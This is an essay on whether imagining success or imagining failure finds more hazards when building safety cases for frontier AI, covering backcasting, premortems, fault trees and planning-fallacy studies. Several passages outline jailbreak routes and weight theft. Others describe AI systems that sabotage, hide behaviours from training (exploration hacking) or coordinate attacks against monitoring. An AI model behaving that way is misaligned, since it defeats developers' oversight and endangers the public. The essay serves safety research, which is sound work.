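# Imagined success and imagined failure as planning tools for AI safety cases

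## Safety cases and the two ways of looking for hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's adoption of formal safety cases to 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, medicine, car making and defence have since adopted safety cases.

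In the past few years, safety cases have come into use for AI, particularly for frontier systems, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, together with the tools and safeguards around them. Anyone arguing that such a system is safe must first work out how it could do harm. One way is to suppose that the system turned out safe and ask what made it so. Another is to suppose that it caused a disaster and ask why. Managers and psychologists have tried both on ordinary plans, under names such as backcasting and premortem. It is much less clear which reveals more hazards when the plan is to release a powerful AI model.

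### What a safety case contains

A developer who wants to release a chatbot might claim that it gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. This is the top claim. It is too vague to test, so the developer specifies the version of the model, the filters around it, who can use it and for how long. The developer also defines the claim's terms. A novice might be someone with no laboratory training, and serious help might be help well beyond what a search engine gives. Hawkins does the same for an insulin pump whose makers claim that it is "adequately safe for routine use", with separate notes that specify the pump's design and define "routine" and "adequate".

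Sub-claims support the top claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply the method to advanced AI, describes a pattern that fits the chatbot, called the inability argument. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out strategies that a user could follow to reach the harmful result. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, and that the training brings out whatever ability the model has. The developer must also show that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, even if people modify it, and that the red team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the users will be. Clymer and colleagues think this last claim could be hard to justify. The evidence at the bottom of the safety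 case consists of test scores, training records and perhaps trials with volunteers.

If the model passes the proxy tasks, the inability argument no longer holds. The developer then has to argue that filters and monitoring keep users from exploiting the ability, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. They expected developers to shift toward control arguments as models grew stronger.

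Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. As Hawkins says, most safety arguments are inductive, so good evidence makes the top claim probable but does not prove it.

The developer writes the safety case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it. Hawkins proposes that developers also challenge their own argument at every level of the tree before independent reviewers see it.

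Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues report, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety cases as becoming central to AI governance, but warns that the older safety-case practice relies on known failure modes and stable designs, which AI systems lack. As of late 2026, developers also publish risk reports, which assess the risk their own models pose and serve some of the purposes of a safety case. Frontier AI still has few settled standards like those car makers follow, so a safety case depends a good deal on which hazards the developer thinks to look for.

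### Why an unlisted hazard does so much damage

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. AI researchers often speak of threat models, which Feakins and colleagues treat as close to what safety engineers call hazardous events. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity, and nobody can estimate it for a hazard that hasn't been identified.

In Hawkins's pump example, the engineers' hazard log has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each gets a sub-claim, and the top claim rests on all three. The log omits allergic reaction, although experience with earlier pumps had shown that some patients react to the materials. Even if the engineers had established all three sub-claims beyond any doubt, the top claim would not follow, because it also depends on the list being complete, and the list is not complete.

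The chatbot case can fail in the same way. Suppose the red team lists three routes: a novice asks outright for instructions, presents the request as fiction, or spreads it over many innocent-looking conversations. The developer tests all three and finds that none works. But a novice might already have published instructions and only want help working out why each attempt failed. The tests didn't cover that route, so their results, though still true, together no longer support the top claim.

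A missed hazard also weakens the claims above it in the safety case. In Feakins and colleagues' example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and one of its two branches covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If the biological part omits a route to harm, that branch is unsupported, and so is the top claim. The omission removes a reason for thinking the system safe without proving it dangerous, and because nobody has noticed, everyone keeps relying on that reason. Gallop's thesis on risk identification, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes unidentified risks as "implicitly assumed and unmanaged".

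Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety arguments often leave out threat models and that evaluators may not notice. Hawkins offers two remedies for an incomplete hazard log. The developer can argue that the search for hazards was thorough, with qualified people and a rigorous process, and can set up a way for users to report new hazards once the product is in use. Reporting makes sense for a skin reaction but is a poor safeguard against a biological weapon, because the first report might come only after a catastrophe. For hazards of that kind, safety depends mostly on the original search.

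### Success framing and failure framing

Success framing means supposing that the good outcome has happened and asking what caused it. Failure framing does the same for the bad outcome.

For the chatbot, a team using success framing might imagine that the first year has ended and no novice has got serious help. The team might explain this by supposing that the model refused direct requests, the filter caught disguised ones, business customers who built products on the model kept the filter on, and somebody read the alerts. Safety depends on these conditions, so the team can identify hazards by asking what happens if one of them fails, for example if nobody reads the alerts.

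With failure framing, the team imagines the same date, but with a novice who did get help. The team might immediately think of a business customer who had switched the filter off. So the two framings can lead to the same hazard, though one may take more steps. In principle, a patient team could produce the same list of hazards with either framing. Experiments are needed to find out whether real teams do, and the answer depends on what they think of first and when they stop.

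### Outcome, certainty and direction

Popular accounts of these exercises tend to conflate three things that can vary separately: whether the imagined outcome is good or bad, whether people treat it as certain or only possible, and whether they reason backward from it or forward from the present.

In a premortem, members of a group are told that their plan has failed, and each writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), stresses that the exercise treats the failure as certain. Team members say what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight, and it works as well for success as for failure. The version of the premortem that imagines success is called a preparade, or, by some researchers, a promortem.

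An imagined outcome can also be changed without changing when it happens. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or another person succeeding or failing, in the past, the present or the future. The study examined what people named as causes, so its results are not evidence about hazards.

The terms for direction cause the most confusion. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagined success with imagined failure and called the first "forward" and the second "backward" reasoning, although both groups were told to start from a finished outcome. These labels distinguish good outcomes from bad ones and have little to do with direction in time. *Backward planning* (2016) did study direction in time, and how it affects people's predictions of when they will finish a task.

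In backcasting, planners choose a desired end state and work backward to the conditions and steps it requires. A premortem also starts from the end, but participants don't have to reconstruct the steps in reverse order. Once they have thought of a cause, they may well work forward from it to explain the failure.

| Exercise | Imagined outcome | Status of the outcome | Direction of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
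| Backcasting | Good | Fixed as the end state | Backward, through the steps it requires |
| Premortem | Bad | Certain | Backward, from failure to causes |
| Preparade | Good | Certain | Backward, from success to causes |
| Ordinary risk brainstorming | Bad | Possible | Usually forward, from the plan to its troubles |

As the table shows, a premortem and a preparade differ only in the outcome, so comparing them is a direct test of imagining success against imagining failure. A premortem and a brainstorming session about risks both concern a bad outcome, but they differ in certainty and usually in direction. Gallop's thesis made this second comparison, so a developer cannot learn from it whether imagining success would have done worse, however well the premortem did.

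### What "finding more hazards" could mean

The simplest measure is the number of hazards on the list, and the best-known figure in this field is a count of this kind. In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who treated an event as having certainly occurred produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as something that might occur. Jason Collins notes in his review of the evidence, *The premortem*, that they did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein nevertheless reported the finding as a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly, which is a much stronger claim.

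A long list may contain many poor entries, so it also helps to assess how plausible and how novel each one is. For example, "the user asks for instructions" is a plausible route, but every reviewer already has it in mind. *The premortem* describes an experiment by Gallop and colleagues in which a panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a quality risk.

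The most important measure for a safety case is coverage, the share of the real hazards that the list contains. A longer list can have lower coverage. If there are ten real routes to harm, a team that lists twenty routes but includes only four of the real ones has 40% coverage, while a team that lists eight and includes six of the real ones has 60%. Measuring coverage requires knowing what the real hazards are. Gallop and colleagues did this by basing their exercise on a historical project and having the panel check which of the risks missed in the real case each team named. Developers of a new AI model have no such record to check against, and Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

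Finally, identifying a hazard makes people safer only if it changes the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams who ran premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams came up with 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

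### Why lower confidence is a different result

Many experiments on these exercises measure confidence rather than any of those five things, usually by having people rate how likely the plan is to succeed before and after the exercise. Klein lists finding problems and curbing overconfidence as separate benefits, and an exercise can achieve one without the other.

The chatbot's developers might put the chance that their claim holds at 95% before a premortem and at 80% after it. They may have found a new route to failure. But explaining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, so an hour spent explaining failure could lower the figure without adding anything to the hazard log. If 95% was right, the exercise has made the estimate worse. A drop in confidence is still useful if the developers began too sure of themselves, since doubt may lead them to search harder. That would be a reason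 to expect them to find more hazards later, but someone would still have to count the hazards they found.

Keysor and colleagues collected ratings of confidence and of how well people understood the plan. They concluded that a small change in procedure had led to better idea generation, but the ratings cannot establish this. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) examined what people did as well as how they felt. Participants were less confident after a premortem than after a preparade, but the two groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

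## Working backwards from a safe outcome

Backcasting is the most fully developed form of success framing. Energy researchers worked it out in the 1970s and 1980s. A developer who builds a safety case downward from its top claim does something very similar.

Planners choose an end state and a date for reaching it. They then work backwards through the conditions the end state requires until they reach steps that someone can take now, and they mark any condition that nobody yet knows how to meet.

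For the chatbot, the end state might again be a first year in which no novice gets serious help. The model must still refuse dangerous requests in the twelfth month, including ones phrased in ways nobody had thought of at release. So the developer has to spot new tricks and block them within days. That requires people on call from the first day and a safe way to update the filter, which they should rehearse at least a month before release. The developer knows how to arrange all this. But the end state might also require a way to tell a would-be attacker from a biology student who asks the same questions. If the developer has no such method, it marks that condition as unmet. Until someone finds a method, the developer must either do without one or give up the claim.

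Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, divide backcasting into four steps. Participants define the problem, describe the future they want, trace paths between that future and the present, and choose actions to begin following those paths. In COOL, a Dutch climate project, the goal was an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and participants named the main obstacles and ways to overcome them. Backcasting can therefore reveal hazards, though people look for them mostly along the paths they have already drawn. Wilson and colleagues note that some studies described as backcasting reason back from the future, while others start from the present with the end-point in mind.

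### What backcasting was for

In the 1970s most energy forecasters extended existing trends. They predicted fast-growing demand and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, instead began with a society that used little energy and got it from renewable sources, and asked what would lead to it. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), John Robinson named the method and described it as setting policy goals and then working out how to meet them. His procedure centred on a model of the economy in the final year, from which he derived how much energy people would need.

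*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed working backwards from a desirable future to study changes 20 to 100 years ahead. Robinson wanted to know whether such futures were feasible and what they would mean for society and the environment. He did not offer the results as blueprints. He saw that planners could also use the method to work out how to avoid a future they did not want, but it has remained associated with desirable ones.

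Testing feasibility is easier than finding hazards. Lovins needed only one workable path to show that a low-energy society was possible, but a developer who claims that a chatbot is safe has to address every serious route to harm. Someone used to backcasting may therefore stop too early, after one convincing story of how things went well.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists two limitations in its guide to backcasting. People can be too optimistic even when they work backward, and the method "doesn't support divergent or creative thinking". The department recommends exploring a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first. This is practical advice rather than experimental evidence, but the second limitation matters for a safety case because thinking of an unlisted hazard takes creative thinking.

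### Building a safety case from the top down

The top claim of a safety case describes the end state, and the sub-claims are the conditions it requires. A sub-claim with no evidence is a condition the developer has not met. A safety case differs from a backcast mainly in timing. Backcasters put conditions in order because some must come before others, whereas most claims in a safety case must be true at the same time, for as long as the system is in use.

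Clymer and colleagues set out six steps for building such an argument:

1. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy and the decision at issue, for example giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window. Clymer and colleagues call the whole collection of models, other software and people the macrosystem.
2. The developer specifies unacceptable outcomes. It breaks the claim that the macrosystem won't cause a catastrophe into more concrete ones, such as that the models' weights will stay on the company's servers. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
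3. The developer justifies assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outsiders will not steal the weights.
4. It divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of a model together with a second model that monitors its output.
5. It looks for ways in which a subsystem acting alone could bring about an unacceptable outcome, and argues that the chance is low enough.
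6. It does the same for subsystems acting together. Many copies might attack at once, for instance, so that nobody has time to react.

For step five, suppose there are 1,000 subsystems, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because a developer who catches one attempt will respond. In their simplest case, the developer withdraws every system after catching the first attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if another attempt succeeds before then. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. If attempts are independent and keep coming, the chance that a success comes first is s/(s + c). With s at 0.01 and c at 0.5, that is about 2%. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not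 independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure. They suggest allowing the system some practice attempts before measuring s.

Although the top claim describes success, steps two, five and six make the developer think about failure. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers suppose a component has failed and work out the consequences. For step two, however, they give an example of how to break down the claim but no method of searching for outcomes. They also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would read alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, had gone further and proposed turning safety cases into risk cases, so that evaluators would concentrate on what could fail.

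### Published backcasts for AI

*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, is something like a backcast for AI development as a whole. It lists the major goals that a company like Anthropic would have to achieve for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well, arranged in three stages. Developers first prepare, then have AI systems do much of the remaining safety research, and finally live in a world that such systems have transformed. The essay is the looser kind of backcast that Wilson and colleagues describe, because its end state is fixed but its stages run forward from the present.

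A reader who commented on *The Checklist* preferred an end state in which people could trust AI systems at least as much as well-regarded humans, both in judgment and in alignment, meaning that the systems pursue the aims people intend. The systems would have to be competent at philosophy, for example, and make a real effort on questions whose answers nobody can check. The reader also wanted more than three years between reaching that point and having to build much more capable systems. The weaker goal of ruling out egregious misalignment does not guarantee any of these conditions, so a backcaster's choice of end state partly determines which problems they notice. Carlsmith chose his end state carefully in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Earlier in the same series of essays, he had defined what it would mean to solve the alignment problem before outlining how people might do so.

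The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does not think anyone can yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. Its researchers instead write sketches of the arguments and evidence they expect a full safety case to contain. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team explained how it uses these sketches to decide what research to fund. The team starts from the claim that an AI system is honest and works down to what a developer would have to show. Where it cannot complete the argument, it tries to restate the gap as a problem that specialists in other fields, such as theoretical computer science, could solve.

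Its main example is debate, a training method meant to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. The team names several conditions that nobody can yet meet. In some debate games, honesty is far harder than deception (the obfuscated arguments problem). A model might also avoid trying certain behaviours in training so that training cannot reinforce them (exploration hacking). Even if mathematicians could guarantee that the model errs in only a small fraction of cases, a capable model might choose which ones.

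The team already knew some of this before working backward. It credits earlier experiments with exposing the obfuscated arguments problem. It also already knew about exploration hacking, but one member wrote in the discussion under the post that the exercise had led them to see it as a larger part of the problem.

UK AISI also organises its funding by breaking large goals into parts. It plans to direct money and effort to a systematically mapped set of alignment problems. Its Alignment Project is a grant programme that was expected to reopen for applications in summer 2026. UK AISI set researchers two goals for the project: find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and find ways to design systems that don't try. It then broke these goals into questions for separate disciplines.

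A backcast is most informative when the people writing it admit that a condition will probably not be met. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic wrote that before developers come to depend on models that might sabotage their work, they should ideally understand alignment well enough to trust a training process that appears to have succeeded. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would reach this understanding in time. A developer that agrees can't base its safety case on that trust and needs another argument.

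### One argument, two trees

Suppose the chatbot's safety case rests on three conditions:

- A: the model lacks the ability to give serious help.
- B: the model's refusals hold.
- C: account screening keeps attackers out.

The deployment is safe if A holds, or if B and C both hold. The developer thinks B is not enough alone, because an attacker with unlimited accounts could keep trying until they got past the refusals. C is not enough alone either, because some attackers have clean records.

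Clymer and colleagues give a real argument of the same form to justify a standard that Anthropic had adopted for protecting its weights. The argument is that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the company monitors them well enough.

Engineers can draw the chatbot argument as a success tree, with "the deployment is safe" at the top, or as a fault tree, with "the deployment is unsafe" at the top. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) defines success in such a tree as the failure not happening.

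A success set is a group of conditions that makes the deployment safe if they all hold, with none that could be left out. There are two, {A} and {B, C}. A failure set is a group of conditions that makes the deployment unsafe if they all fail, again with none that could be left out. Every failure set includes A, because the deployment is safe whenever A holds. It also includes B or C, because together they keep the deployment safe if only A fails. The failure sets are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}. The group {A, B, C} is not a failure set, because either B or C could be left out.

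Now suppose that A has a 0.5 chance of failing, B a 0.1 chance and C a 0.2 chance, and that the failures are independent. These are the possible situations:

| A holds? | B holds? | C holds? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | Either way | 0.50 | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.36 | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | 0.09 | Unsafe |
| No | No | Yes | 0.04 | Unsafe |
| No | No | No | 0.01 | Unsafe |

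With the success tree, the developer adds the 0.5 chance that A holds to the chance that A fails while B and C hold, which is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The total is 0.86, which leaves a 0.14 chance of failure. With the fault tree, the developer adds the chances of the two failure sets, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. This sum double-counts the 0.01 chance that all three conditions fail, so the developer subtracts 0.01 and again gets 0.14.

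The figure depends on the assumption of independence. Refusals might fail 18% of the time in a model that has the dangerous ability and only 2% of the time in one that lacks it. The overall rate would still be 10%, but the chance of an unsafe deployment would rise to 0.172. Both trees would give this figure too.

### Why the trees always agree

The general rule uses what engineers call a structure function. Tröger (2013), in *Dependability Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, gives each component a variable x that equals 1 if the component works and 0 if it doesn't. The structure function φ equals 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it fails. For the chatbot,

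φ = 1 − (1 − x_A)(1 − x_B x_C).

For the fault tree, let y = 1 − x, so that y equals 1 when a condition fails. The deployment is unsafe when 1 − φ equals 1, and substituting gives

1 − φ = y_A [1 − (1 − y_B)(1 − y_C)].

In words, A fails and at least one of B and C fails. Since φ is always 0 or 1, the chance of failure is 1 minus the chance of success for any conditions, independent or not.

The success sets also determine the failure sets, and vice versa. A group of failures makes the deployment unsafe exactly when it includes the failure of at least one condition from every success set. If it misses a success set, all the conditions in that set may still hold, and they are enough for safety. This assumes that restoring a condition never makes the system less safe. A filter so strict that it drove people to an unmonitored copy of the model would violate that assumption, though the two trees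 would still give matching probabilities.

### A hazard missing from both trees

Now suppose there is a 0.05 probability that someone steals the model's weights. The thief would need no account and could train the refusals away, so the theft would bypass both B and C. The theft would do no harm if the model lacked the dangerous ability. The developer therefore needs a fourth condition, D, that the weights stay secure. The success sets become {A} and {B, C, D}, and there is a new failure set, {A, D}. The chance of failure is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.158.

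The earlier figure of 0.14 was too low, and neither tree could have revealed the error because both contained only conditions A, B and C. Turning a success tree into a fault tree changes how the conditions combine but does not add any, so the two calculations would have agreed and both been wrong. Comparing the trees can check the developer's logic, but not whether the list of conditions is complete.

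A team using success framing might have thought of theft by asking what has to be true for refusals and screening to matter, since one answer is that attackers have to go through the company's service. A team using failure framing might have pictured the attacker at work and asked where the model came from. A team following Clymer and colleagues would have met the problem in step three, because the security of the weights is one of their examples. Once a team has settled on a list of conditions and how they combine, success and failure framing are equivalent, so they can differ only in what they lead people to put on the list.

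### NASA's reasons for analysing failure

Engineers nonetheless clearly prefer to analyse failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend this for several reasons, though they acknowledge that people may be drawn to the optimistic view of a system.

One argument for analysing failure rather than success is that people agree more easily about what counts as failure. They may argue over whether an aircraft is a success if its designers gave up some speed or range, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. This is a good reason not to analyse everything that a system is meant to do. The argument is weaker in a safety case, where success means only that the harm didn't occur. If the harm is giving a novice serious help, for example, the same definition of "serious help" applies to both the success tree and the fault tree.

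Stamatelatos and colleagues also see failures as distinct events, such as a valve not opening, and success as a matter of degree. They admit that a valve that opens partway is hard to model. Failures of AI systems are often a matter of degree too. A chatbot's help might save a novice an afternoon or a year, and the developer has to set the threshold for failure somewhere between the two.

Stamatelatos and colleagues also favour analysing failure because in practice there are more ways to succeed than to fail, so it takes less work. They report that three fault trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman missile system, and estimate that covering the various definitions of success for a complex system could take several hundred models. But the Minuteman engineers needed only three trees because they had already decided which three events to worry about, among them accidental ignition of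 the motor. Deciding which events to worry about is a large part of the work for a frontier AI system.

There can be more ways to fail than to succeed. Suppose a safety case contains three arguments, any of which would be enough, and each depends on four conditions of its own. There are three success sets, one for each argument. For the system to be unsafe, one condition has to fail in each argument, which can happen in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. If the system instead needs three things and there are four ways to provide each, there are 64 success sets and three failure sets. A developer who relies on several independent layers of defence is closer to the first situation, so the success tree may be much shorter.

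The last reason is that the arithmetic is easier. When failures are rare, an engineer can add up the chances of the failure sets and get nearly the right answer. If A, B and C each had a 0.01 chance of failing, adding would give 0.0002, and the exact figure is 0.000199. With the chatbot's larger probabilities, adding gives 0.15 instead of 0.14. The shortcut doesn't work for success, because adding the chatbot's success sets gives 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22, and a probability can't exceed 1. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a pair of valves that have to open and close twice. Counting failures, they need only a few lines to find that the system has a 0.0008 chance of failing, while the success calculation takes three separate paths and long products to reach essentially the same figure. Counting failures does take less work, but software can now do the calculations, and estimates for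 AI systems are usually too rough for the small differences to matter.

These reasons are about defining and calculating failures, and none of them is evidence that people who imagine failure think of more hazards. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that to find a complete set of accident sequences, analysts should work forward from possible causes to their effects as well as using fault trees. Analysts who work forward are still imagining a bad outcome.

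Stamatelatos and colleagues' advice on how to draw a fault tree may be more useful to a safety team than their preference for failure. They tell analysts to "think small" and move back one immediate cause at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the analyst first considers whether the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and follows each possibility back from there instead of jumping to a burst main. For the chatbot, this means asking which copy of the model helped the novice before asking why the refusals failed. A stolen copy is then one of the obvious answers. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that such small steps ensure that analysts uncover all the primary causes. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that a fault tree includes only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Even with small steps, an analyst who thinks nobody could steal the weights will leave theft out.

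## Why plans built on success are too optimistic

A developer who plans backward from a safe outcome ends up with dates to meet. The chatbot's developer had to rehearse filter updates at least a month before release and have people on call from the first day. These dates are forecasts of the developer's own work, and people tend to be too optimistic about how their own work will go.

People underestimate how long their own task will take even though they know that similar tasks ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which later researchers usually cite in its 1979 version. Scientists and writers do it despite long experience of missed schedules, and engineers have done it when estimating repairs to power stations. Wishful thinking may be part of the reason, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they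 are penalized for it.

### Predicted and actual completion times

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they guessed an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case guess. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real gap was wider.

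Students who expected to take longer generally did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but most students finished later than they had predicted.

A second study covered everyday tasks. Students expected to finish a piece of academic work in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For jobs such as fixing a bicycle, they predicted 5.0 days and took 9.2. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their academic work by the dates they had predicted, but they did so only 37% of the time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, which counts against the idea that they were only trying to make a good impression.

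### Predicting from a story in which the plan works

Kahneman and Tversky attribute the fallacy to forecasters' focus on the parts of the particular project they are planning. A building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each kind of trouble is unlikely, so the planner discounts it. But if there are ten possible independent delays, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Planners who add slack rarely add enough, because they start from their original date and don't move far from it.

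Buehler and colleagues had students say every thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

The students could remember projects that had run late. They tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. A developer might likewise say that the last filter was late because an engineer left, and see no lesson in it for the next filter.

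Reminding people of their record isn't enough to correct their optimism. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who only made a prediction expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but still predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out what date their usual habit implied for this assignment, then wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

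The students in the third group met their predicted dates about twice as often as those who had only made a prediction (60% against 29%). But their dates were no more accurate. They were off by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 days for those who only predicted. Some had become too pessimistic, which balanced out those who were still too optimistic.

### Writing pessimistic scenarios and ignoring them

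An obvious remedy is to have people imagine the work going badly. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tried this in several ways. In their first experiment, 81 students each wrote either a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic scenario of how they would complete a school assignment. The worst-case scenarios contained an average of 5.85 problems, the realistic ones 0.48 and the best-case ones 0.13. The students' realistic scenarios were therefore almost as free of problems as their best-case ones.

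All the students then predicted when they would really finish. Those who had written worst-case scenarios said 1.37 days before the deadline, and those who had written best-case scenarios said 1.51, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

Newby-Clark and colleagues counted the problems people mentioned, which is closer to counting hazards than a rating of confidence is. They found that people can think of plenty of problems when asked and still leave their forecast unchanged. The experiment doesn't show that success framing finds fewer hazards, because the best-case writers were told to describe everything going well and so had no reason to mention problems. A team using success framing would also ask what the success depended on, and nobody asked these writers that.

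Students who wrote a worst-case scenario before a best-case one ended up about as optimistic as those who wrote the best case first. When students wrote three scenarios of their own choosing, their final predictions followed the first, which was usually the most hopeful.

The students may have reasonably ignored the worst cases because they found them less plausible. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write a story about completing their income tax returns, and specified whether it should be optimistic or pessimistic, and plausible or implausible. Plausibility affected predictions after optimistic stories. Students expected to finish 19.5 days before the deadline if the story was plausible and 11.9 days before it if the story was implausible. After pessimistic stories, the figures were 14.0 and 15.8 days, which did not differ significantly. Students disregarded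 pessimistic stories even when they had made them plausible.

Other students then each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would finish. These readers had no stake in the outcome, and they took the bad news seriously. They predicted that the writer would finish 6.4 days before the deadline if the story was pessimistic and 21.6 days before it if the story was optimistic. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people dismiss unwelcome possibilities in their own projects because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome obstacles.

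Buehler and colleagues had found a similar difference with the computer tutorial. Only 10% of the students doing it mentioned possible problems when predicting their finishing times, compared with 34% to 59% of students predicting for somebody else, depending on what information they had. This suggests that outside reviewers may think of problems that a developer's own staff miss, though the reviewers' forecasts may be no better. The outsiders in the tutorial study predicted finishing times 1.7 days too late on average. Readers of the tax stories made errors in both directions, although they knew the writers were following instructions.

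Simply asking people to consider obstacles has had mixed results, according to *Backward planning* by Wiese, Buehler and Griffin. Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010) found that people who focused on obstacles predicted later finishing times, but Byram (1997) and Hinds (1999) found that asking people to consider problems or surprises made no difference. Wiese and colleagues suspect that people dismiss obstacles they would rather not face, and cite evidence that people do this less when they picture their own task as an outside observer would.

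How much control people have may also matter. Newby-Clark and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which imagining an unwelcome result did change people's forecasts. Those experiments concerned a presidential election and a job search, which people control less than their own homework. A developer controls the building of its filter much as a student controls an essay, and may assume that it can fix whatever goes wrong. It has far less control over what attackers try, so it may take pessimistic scenarios about attacks more seriously, though nobody seems to have tested this.

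### Planning backward from the goal

Practitioners often recommend planning backward, from the last step to the first. Wiese and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether this makes predictions more realistic. Some participants planned backward, some planned forward, and the rest planned in any order they chose. The table shows how long before the deadline each group expected to finish.

| Study | Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | Any order |
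|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting ready for a dinner date at 8 p.m. (imagined) | 232 students | 31.0 minutes | 42.9 minutes | 44.9 minutes |
| 2 | A 12-page paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for finishing early (imagined) | 136 students | 2.25 days | 3.44 days | 3.79 days |
| 3 | A project of their own due within a month | 147 students | 2.77 days | 3.87 days | 4.03 days |
| 4 | A project of their own due within two weeks | 187 people recruited online | 2.57 days | 4.11 days | 3.33 days |

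In every study, backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline. They did not expect the work itself to take more hours.

Only Study 4 compared predictions with actual completion times, for the 125 people who reported that they had finished. Backward planners finished 0.18 days later than they had predicted, forward planners 1.93 days later, and those who planned in any order 1.21 days later. Wiese and colleagues attribute the backward planners' greater accuracy to more cautious predictions, but their figures suggest that this was only part of the reason. In this group, backward planners and those who planned in any order made similar predictions, 2.82 and 3.00 days before the deadline, but the backward planners finished 2.64 days before it and the others 1.79. Most of the gap between these two groups therefore came from when they finished, though the difference in finishing times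 was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

It is less clear whether backward planning helps people notice trouble. Participants rated how much new insight the exercise had given them, for example by making them think of steps they would otherwise have missed. Backward planners gave higher ratings in Studies 1, 2 and 4. In Study 1 they averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 in each of the other groups.

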